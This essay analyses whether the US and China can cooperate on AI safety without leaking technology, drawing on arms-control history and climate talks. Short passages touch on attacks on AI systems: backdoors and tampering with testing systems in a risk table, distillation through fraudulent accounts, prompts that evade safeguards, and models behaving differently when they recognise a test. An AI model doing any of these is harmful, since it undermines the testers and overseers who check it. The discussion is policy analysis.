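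Some safety research helps a rival less directly. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, aims to give evidence that a system is safe to use. In a few cases its discoveries have also inspired model designs that are no safer but need fewer resources, which helps developers who are short of chips. American safety researchers could therefore unintentionally weaken the export controls.

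Tests for dangerous abilities raise a different problem, because a developer who wants a model to be good at hacking can use a hacking test to measure progress or even train the model. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, since they might otherwise miss a danger. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Developers now build that instruction into some of their models. A tester who told a rival about it early would have given away a way to improve the rival's models.

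RAND adds that better safety techniques ("seatbelts and brakes") might lead Chinese organisations to move faster with AI. For instance, the Chinese military might put a model into weapons because it had become more controllable, even though it was still unreliable. This could make the United States less safe even if China learned nothing that narrowed the capability gap. But Chinese scientists' own safety research carries the same risk, and few people would want them to stop.

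The usual reply is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND partly agrees but says a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Most estimates put the capability gap at well under a year, so a method that saved Chinese developers two months would be worth protecting. This argument doesn't apply to methods that American researchers have already published.

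### Which areas of research give away most

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer, ask what AI safety research rival countries could do together. For each of four research areas, they consider whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the country sharing its work, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

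| Area | Example | What a rival might gain | How a partner might do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a developer used to train a model | Details of a data centre's hardware and its weaknesses | Hide a flaw in the method that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Little, if both sides already know what they write down | Steer the standard to favour its own industry |
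| Infrastructure | Testing software or a shared computing cluster | Tools that also help to build more capable models | Plant a backdoor or misuse the computing power |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's abilities and safety | Ways to draw out a model's best performance, or military and biological knowledge | Tamper with models or testing systems it has access to |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, mainly because the work can stick to what both sides already know. For example, a method for checking a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular set of data need not reveal anything else about the model. An evaluator who tried to find out what the data was would be seeking new information. Protocols are easier still, because negotiators can write down established practice and leave out anything sensitive.

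The favourable judgement on verification applies only to research on the methods. Using them could be much more intrusive, since an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also notice how its owner protects it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying people to find flaws, which would make backdoors harder to hide. Methods for checking compute use are at an early stage, so this research is a long way from supporting an agreement.

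Their ranking is expert analysis based on examples. They did not count leaks from past projects or test whether a shared safety method had improved a rival's model. They also deliberately left out the benefits of each kind of cooperation, and ranking by risk alone favours exchanges in which participants share nothing useful.

The most valuable subjects for cooperation may be among the riskier ones. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* lists the topics that scored highest on feasibility and value combined, including the chemical, biological and nuclear threats that models could enable, and biosecurity controls on models. Officials could make little progress on those without discussing evaluations. Singer's own proposal also starts with testing. This is consistent with the paper he co-wrote, which says that countries need not avoid the harder areas and that tests for false or biased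 content are less sensitive than tests for hacking.

### RAND's simpler rule

In January 2025 RAND suggested that the "safer bet" was to avoid technical cooperation. The United States and China could instead discuss how companies manage risk, which AI capabilities should count as "red lines", how to report incidents, and how to run a safety institute. The Americans might learn more than the Chinese about some of these. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing it.

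Bucknall and colleagues agree with RAND about protocols and incident reporting, but the two would treat verification differently because research on it is technical. Bucknall and colleagues' approach seems better here, since a proof of how much compute a developer used might reveal much less than a supposedly non-technical discussion of red lines. To set a red line for biological weapons, for example, two governments would have to decide how much help from a model was too much, and their experts would soon be discussing what models can do.

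At least one kind of protocol could reduce technology transfer. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for protecting model weights, with each country keeping its own defences secret, as countries already do with cryptography. In May, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a "protocol" to keep models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Security standards would help with that, but not for Chinese models whose developers publish the weights. Stronger Chinese security would presumably also make American spying harder.

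### The accusations of "industrial-scale" copying

Chinese developers already get American technology without any safety talks, and the best-documented route in 2026 is distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company told two senators that people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That averages about 26 conversations a day per account. A busy programmer might have as many, which helps explain why such copying is hard to spot.

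The US government repeated the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in a memo that entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns through tens of thousands of surrogate accounts (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill to publicly list and sanction those responsible (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

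On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. They called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them.

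China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charges were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) added that the agencies had provided no evidence. They also cited the ministry's claim in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

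Much of the ministry's reported answer is correct but beside the point. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method. It objects to the fake accounts and to competitors breaking its terms of service, and the answer addresses neither. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to those companies.

Better independent evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which The Straits Times published in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models. The documents show that distillation of American models is common in China, but they don't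 prove that any company ran a covert campaign.

The two governments discussed intellectual-property theft privately at meetings in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials said they were open to acting against it but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. The first AI dialogue still took place about two weeks after the public quarrel in September.

### How much distillation explains

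The American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data, though each side has a reason to prefer its own account.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan expects measures against distillation to slow the updates that Chinese companies make between major releases, because the copied answers help with post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model's skills. He explains that the shortage of compute matters more for flagship models, which first need a very large pretraining run to build their basic abilities.

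Anthropic has warned that models copied through distillation may lack the safeguards of the originals. If so, Chinese developers are getting some American capability without the accompanying precautions. A well-designed safety exchange would try to share the precautions without giving away the capability.

### Spies, colleagues and published papers

Technology can also leak through espionage. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Competitors can use files like these to learn how to build a technology, which they usually cannot learn from a chatbot's answers.

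Hiring and joint research move technology in both directions between the United States and China. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in Beijing, in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that Bucknall and colleagues say greatly advanced the field. The team published the design, so American developers could use it as freely as Chinese ones. In AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers.

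A few meetings of officials about safety seem to add little to these existing leaks, but they could give away a different kind of information. A rival can use distillation to learn how a model answers, but it learns much less about how the developer built or tested the model. A careless safety briefing could disclose those methods. Safety talks therefore still carry some risk, though the existing leaks are a reason to keep it in proportion.

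### Nuclear locks, laboratory visits and a science agreement

The most encouraging precedent is Washington's decision in the early 1960s to describe its nuclear locks to Moscow. RAND says earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped make this possible, and that a lack of such contact later impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them.

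A lock makes a bomb harder to set off without permission but doesn't make it more powerful. Some AI safety methods are harder to separate from the technology. Training a model on human feedback, for example, changes the model itself. A tool for verifying how much compute a developer used is closer to the lock, since it doesn't change the model.

In the 1990s, scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratories, worked with Chinese counterparts on guarding nuclear material and verifying arms control. The exchanges stopped after a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing information about American warheads. The committee's public report of May 1999, known as the Cox Report, described scientific visits as one way China collected secrets. Scholars at Stanford disputed much of the report later that year.

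American intelligence agencies concluded more cautiously in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its work. But they also listed contacts with foreign scientists, publications, press leaks and China's own research as sources, and said nobody could determine how much each had contributed. If an American secret turned up in a Chinese model after a safety exchange, investigators would have similar difficulty tracing its source. Suspicion alone might end the exchange, so both governments would need a good record of what their experts had said.

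In December 2024 the two governments tried to prevent such trouble by narrowing their cooperation. They renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement for five years, but the State Department limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Officials can apply this rule easily, but it excludes all AI safety work, even work that would give little away. Sorting information by how dangerous it is would take more effort but would allow more useful work.

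### Two institutes compare tests for biological misuse

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute both test whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The Chinese side would have something to offer, since Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. If they kept to Singer's limits on prompts and specialist knowledge, the institutes could probably share:

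- what kind of attacker each test assumes, such as a beginner or a trained biologist;
- how to compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine;
- how many testers to use, for how long, and how to settle disagreements between graders;
- how to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test;
- what a developer has to do when a model gets a worrying result.

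They would have to withhold:

- the questions, the correct answers and the model's detailed replies;
- prompts that got past a model's safeguards;
- experts' notes on what a model got wrong, since a list of corrections can serve as instructions;
- biological data used to train or test a model;
- results for models that a company has not released.

Only the last of these is kept secret mainly to protect the American lead. The others would be dangerous no matter who had them, and a careful institute would not publish them at home either. Much of the secrecy would therefore be necessary even if China were an ally.

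It is less clear whether sharing test scores would give away technology. If the American institute said that a new model had passed a certain level, its Chinese counterpart would learn that the level was attainable and roughly how far ahead the Americans were. The institutes could avoid this by discussing only models that anyone can already use. They may have to do this at first. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give Britain's institute its latest model to test before release, and an American company is unlikely to give China's institute more access than Britain's.

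The campaign against distillation could also hinder safety testing, because testers, like copiers, send a model thousands of unusual prompts. The three American agencies advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The agencies wanted companies to inform legitimate researchers, but if a company failed to recognise a Chinese institute as legitimate, the institute might unknowingly test a deliberately worsened model and conclude that it was safe.

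An open-weight model such as Kimi K3 would avoid this problem, because the institutes could each test their own copy privately and compare only the overall results. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the prompts private. But if one institute found a serious danger and the other found none, the second would learn only that its test was missing something. To find out what, it might need to see the prompts that the first had agreed to withhold.

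## What arms control between rivals shows

Arms control negotiators face the same problem as the two institutes. A government must prove to a rival that it is keeping a promise without revealing information that would help the rival win a war, and most governments that have tried this have failed.

Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A government could remove that fear by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that it often refuses because the inspectors would also see things that could help the inspectors' own side attack.

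### The price of letting inspectors in

Their mathematical model has one state that can arm and another that can offer it a deal not to. Leaving aside a small discount for future payoffs, the first state will keep the deal if:

chance of discovery × value of the deal ≥ (chance the weapon works × advantage it brings) − cost of building it

Suppose a state has a 20% chance of completing a weapon that would be worth 30 to it, and trying to build it costs 1. Cheating is then worth 5 on average. If the other side can offer at most 10 for compliance, the state will comply only if it expects at least a 50% chance of being discovered. A finished weapon is sure to be discovered, which provides 20 of those 50 percentage points. Spies or inspectors must provide the other 30, so they need to catch an unfinished weapon at least 37.5% of the time.

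Now suppose that any inspection able to catch more than 30% would reveal so much that the inspecting government would rather attack than keep the deal. No level of inspection would then work for both sides, even though both would be better off with a deal.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared a coup more than the suspicion that he still had weapons. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If Beijing refused inspectors, Washington would likewise not know whether it was hiding violations or had other reasons.

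Between the world wars, the great powers were more successful at arms control when it didn't require inspectors. They agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They couldn't agree on limits for armies or air forces, partly because Britain did not want foreigners to find out how low its military stocks had fallen.

Inspection may not be the main obstacle, however, because even a perfect method would not help if one side thought it was about to win the race. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that each wants the best terms for itself as well as the shared benefits. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that governments have used negotiations to gain an advantage as well as to make war less likely.

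### Weapons that look like civilian products

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) applies the same reasoning to 24 military technologies. It examines how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and businesses use each technology. Inspectors have to look closely when the two uses look alike, and a close inspection reveals a great deal about other military and business activities when the technology is widely used.

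"Dual Use Deception", a 2023 paper by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that agreements are hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is so widely used that inspections would expose other secrets. It places cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, motor vehicles and, since 1970, space technology in this "dead zone". For example, the superpowers failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Nuclear technology is easier to control. A civilian enrichment plant looks much like a military one, but it stands apart from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little else by visiting it.

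American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but agreed to limit them in 1972, without inspections. Both studies suggest they could agree because they no longer needed inspectors to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think missiles also became easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the missiles went into underground silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch sites.

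Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities, although governments would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done. Their forecast about AI goes beyond their data, because they excluded technologies that merely improve other weapons and they describe AI as an enabling technology of roughly that kind.

### The hotline, the test ban and the navies

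Some of the most durable Cold War agreements limited behaviour. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. It restricted neither side's weapons, and each side could check it by sending test messages. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship. The two countries later added risk reduction centres that are staffed around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that on 11 September 2001 the United States used these centres to reassure the Kremlin that its defensive measures were not aimed at Russia.

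The test ban of August 1963 covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from abroad. Underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, so the negotiators left underground tests out. Radioactive fallout declined, but both countries kept testing underground for decades.

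In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships often manoeuvred dangerously close to each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks on the other side's ships. It did not limit the size of either navy. Crews could see violations for themselves, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

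Agreements like these can outlast larger ones. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States responded by withholding data and inspection visits. But it continued to give Russia advance notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). The Arms Control Association reported that American intelligence found Russia did not exceed New START's central limits after the suspension. The treaty expired in February 2026, but the two countries still carry out several Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risk.

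### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not count these missiles reliably, because crews could move the launchers at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and at almost any missile-related site. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either.

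In the second round, the negotiators settled on much narrower access. The Americans proposed that inspectors watch a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Both sides knew that inspectors might miss some violations. Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals used secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The better inspection method and the Soviet leaders' change of mind raised the level of inspection that both sides could tolerate.

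By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Later that decade, according to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and left it in 2019. China, which was never a party, had meanwhile built a large force of missiles in the banned range, and the Trump administration gave this as another reason to leave.

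The Soviet Union was breaking other agreements while it negotiated this one. It had developed a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it encrypted missile-test data that it was supposed to share. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, conclude that past cheating need not prevent a useful agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped.

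The destruction of the missiles supports Egel and Vaynman's argument, because inspectors could confirm it regardless of what Moscow did with its radar. The treaty's last years better fit the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint, since Washington took five years to leave after publicly accusing Moscow of a violation.

### Germs and atoms

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Moscow blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size mainly from scientists who left around the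 end of the Cold War. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 also deals with a technology with civilian uses, but the treaty provides for inspections. Five recognised nuclear powers may keep their weapons. The other members promise not to acquire any and open their civilian nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vaynman and Volpe report that West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

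Some governments cheated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq hid a weapons programme from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea broke the treaty before announcing its withdrawal in 2003. The agency has since gained broader powers to look for undeclared sites, and 142 states had accepted those powers by the end of 2024. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, well below the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared there might be in the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American alliances and threats also discouraged countries from building a bomb.

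### Calls that Beijing did not answer

A hotline helps only if the other side answers it. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and damaging the American plane, which landed on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official, although the two presidents had agreed to a direct line three years earlier. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

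China has refused calls from rival governments during crises. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry declined, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. In March 1969, while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, a Chinese telephone operator refused to connect the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to Mao Zedong.

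China's silence in 2001 and 2023 has at least two possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. In 2001, Chinese officials may not have dared to speak before their leaders had settled on a position. Authorizing a duty officer in advance to exchange basic facts could help with that. In 2023, by its own account, Beijing refused to talk as a show of displeasure, and no change in staffing or equipment would have fixed that. The new incident channel for AI could fail for either reason.

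Political disputes have also interrupted regular meetings. Beijing cancelled several military dialogues, including one on safety at sea, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China agreed to resume the military talks when Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023. The American and Soviet navies generally continued their safety meetings during similar disputes.

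China and the United States adopted their own rules for encounters between ships and aircraft in 2014. In October 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts in two years. Beijing blames American surveillance near its coast. The Soviet and American navies shadowed each other across the same seas, so both gained from restraint. By contrast, American forces operate near China far more often than the reverse, and Beijing may not want American crews to feel safe there.

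### The pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. The pledge did not ban ordinary espionage. It provided for no inspections, so victims and security companies would have to notice break-ins and work out who was responsible. It is a good test of the idea that rivals can limit behaviour in the dead zone, because it restricted what hackers stole but not the tools they used.

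The most useful public figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the security company FireEye of 72 groups it suspected of being based in China. The study's monthly count of successful attacks fell from over 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and below five by May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. American security executives and government advisers told Reuters at the time that Beijing appeared to be keeping its promise (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

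Nearly half of the fall came before July 2015, so the pledge cannot explain that part. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* describes the 2014 American indictment of five Chinese military hackers as another possible cause. FireEye also mentioned Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the publicity about Chinese hacking.

The timing of the rest of the decline fits the pledge better. By Lawfare's reading of FireEye's chart, there were fewer than ten compromises a month from autumn 2015, which puts much of the remaining decline within a few months of the pledge. But Washington was threatening sanctions in those same months, and the figures can't show whether the pledge or the threat caused the decline. The threat may well have led to both the pledge and the decline.

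The counts are also an imperfect measure of compliance. They include attacks in many countries and for any purpose, while the pledge covered only theft for commercial gain. FireEye could count only the attacks it detected, so the counts would also have fallen if hackers had become stealthier. According to its summary, reposted by Strategic Study India (2016), 13 China-based groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye did not show that each of these attacks broke the pledge.

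By November 2018, American officials were openly accusing China of violating the pledge. The next month the Justice Department charged two hackers, whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their customers. Beijing denied the accusations. The two countries were by then in a trade war, so China had less to lose by breaking the pledge and Washington had more reason to publicise violations.

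The pledge probably helped reduce commercial theft for a year or two, while Beijing expected serious consequences for breaking it. That would be a modest success for a promise without inspectors, but it depended on private companies that could detect attacks and a president ready to punish China for them.

### The nuclear talks China suspended

On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials held a rare meeting on nuclear arms control in Washington. The Americans asked for more openness about China's growing arsenal and more communication about reducing risks, including in space, according to Bloomberg's *US, China Held Nuclear Arms Talks Before Xi-Biden Meeting* (2023). In July 2024, China suspended the talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

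Four months after the suspension, Biden and Xi still affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could do that in one sentence at a summit, without opening any military site to inspection or resuming the talks.

China's reluctance fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow* cites estimates of about 620 Chinese warheads and 5,000 American ones. The smaller force depends more on keeping its weapons' locations secret, so inspections would expose China more than the United States. Beijing argues publicly that its arsenal is too small for it to negotiate on the same terms. It may also want to finish building first. Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* reports that after the Shenzhen summit, Trump doubted anyone would agree to give up half of a large arsenal.

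Beijing has been more willing to take small steps. It has no agreement with Washington to give notice of missile launches, but it voluntarily did so before tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Mint, citing CNN, reports that the Chinese side was the first to suggest visits to each other's nuclear facilities, perhaps beginning with laboratories. The discussions were informal and had produced no agreement by October 2026. Beijing may be willing to consider laboratory visits because they would reveal much less than a count of missiles.

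### China's compliance, treaty by treaty

McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration. He writes that China's record of keeping its arms control commitments is poor but doesn't say which ones it broke. The record varies a good deal:

| Commitment | What the United States alleges | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, joined in 1992 | A Chinese state company sold Pakistan parts for enriching uranium in the mid-1990s; Washington now says the government has ended direct involvement in nuclear proliferation | Poor at first, then better |
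| Promises on missile exports, 1990s and 2000 | Chinese companies and individuals still supply missile parts and materials | Poor, though the government's own role is often unclear |
| Biological Weapons Convention, joined in 1984 | China may not have eliminated an old weapons programme | Unresolved; the treaty has no routine inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Some Chinese research on drugs and toxins could have military uses | Unresolved |
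| Voluntary halt to nuclear tests, 1996 | China secretly tested a weapon in 2020 | Disputed |
| Rules for encounters at sea and in the air, 2014 | Chinese pilots make dangerous intercepts | Poor by the American count |
| Pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | China had broken it by 2018 | Probably kept in part, then broken |

McGuire's judgement fits the non-binding promises better than the treaties. On missile exports, the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) says that "Chinese entities" continue to supply restricted goods and that Washington worries about weak export controls. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on it, attributes some of the supplies simply to China. Beijing is responsible for enforcing its own rules, but failing to stop a smuggler is different from ordering the shipment. The same distinction would matter if a Chinese AI company broke an agreement.

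Most of the evidence comes from the US government, which has its own interests. The State Department uses "violation" only when it has concluded that a country broke a binding agreement, and "concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. Its 2025 compliance report has an entry on China under the Biological Weapons Convention but none in the chapter on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. American officials cite a signal from a seismic station in Kazakhstan as evidence of the alleged nuclear test, but The Washington Times (2026) notes that some experts originally questioned whether the explosion took place.

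A Chinese official could also question whether the United States would stay in an agreement. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Leaving a treaty under its own terms is legal, unlike secretly breaking it, but either can leave the other side without the protection it expected.

The larger gap in China's record is that Beijing has hardly ever accepted a limit that required it to give up something it badly wanted. It has never agreed to cap its nuclear forces. The record therefore can't show whether Beijing would keep an agreement that slowed its AI industry.

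### Did crises produce the agreements?

The hotline and the test ban are good evidence for McGuire's view that a bad enough scare makes rivals willing to restrain themselves. China offers some evidence too, since it signed its first agreement with Washington on safety at sea in 1998, after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996.

American and Soviet nuclear negotiations had achieved some results before the Cuban missile crisis. In 1959 the two countries and ten others signed the Antarctic Treaty. Agreement was easy because neither superpower needed Antarctica for its defence, but the treaty still banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and let members inspect one another's stations. Negotiations on a test ban had also begun in 1958, so the crisis pushed forward work that diplomats had already started.

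During the 1969 border conflict, Chinese leaders feared a Soviet nuclear attack and moved many senior officials out of Beijing, but the scare did not lead China to seek arms control with Moscow. The 2001 aircraft collision and the 2023 balloon incident with the United States did not make Beijing answer crisis calls reliably either. A scare can convince leaders that they need an agreement or that they need more weapons.

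A crisis doesn't solve the problem of inspection. Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers could not agree on how to check for underground nuclear tests, so their 1963 test ban did not cover them. The 1972 missile limits owed more to satellite monitoring than to a crisis, and the INF treaty owed more to a new method of inspection and new leaders in Moscow. Egel and Vaynman note that rivals have signed agreements in periods of both tension and calm. Vaynman has since argued in her book *Enemies in Agreement* that domestic political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make agreements possible, according to New Books Network.

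Washington can try to negotiate without waiting for an AI disaster, and it should not expect one to make Beijing cooperative. It would do better to have a draft agreement ready, as the test-ban negotiators more or less did, in case something changes the leaders' minds.

### Why famous treaties can mislead

People who argue for an AI agreement usually cite the hotline, the test ban and the NPT. They seldom mention the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, which makes success look more common than it was. A fair comparison would include failed talks and the subjects nobody thought worth discussing. Vaynman and Volpe try to correct for this by examining every technology that fits their definition of a weapon, but only five of their cases fall in the dead zone, and one of those is motor vehicles, from which we can learn little about cyber weapons or AI.

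Some treaties also succeeded because they required little. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, where neither superpower had much interest in putting them because submarines hid them better. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, three years before it signed the convention against them. If governments mostly ban what they don't want, a long record of compliance shows little about whether a treaty can change their behavior. Dodge and Hochberg cite the strategist Colin Gray's stronger view that meaningful limits between such adversaries are politically impossible. The INF treaty is the best evidence against him, since both sides destroyed modern missiles they had recently built and deployed.

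The selection can also make treaties look worse than they were. A treaty that collapses in a public quarrel is easier to remember than 30 years of routine launch notices, and nobody can count the collisions that the Incidents at Sea Agreement prevented.

Undiscovered cheating distorts the record in the other direction, by making treaties look more effective than they were. For most of the 1980s, outsiders could suspect that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but could not measure it. If scientists from the programme had not defected and described it, the Biological Weapons Convention might now be cited as evidence that treaties can work without inspectors.

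## What climate cooperation with China shows

Climate change is probably the closest precedent for the AI risks that the United States and China share, because it harms both countries and neither can stop it alone. Washington also spent years trying to keep the issue separate from its other disputes with Beijing, so the record is a fair test of whether selective cooperation can work while the wider relationship gets worse.

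The talks produced real commitments, including some that Beijing had never made before. It is much harder to show that those commitments changed either country's emissions. Both governments have also broken off the cooperation, Beijing for about three months and Washington for years.

### An agreement on refrigerants

In June 2013 Obama and Xi agreed to work together on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Companies had adopted HFCs to replace ozone-damaging chemicals that governments were phasing out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but many are potent greenhouse gases. According to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013), a global phase-down could avoid the equivalent of 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, or roughly two years of the world's emissions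 at the time.

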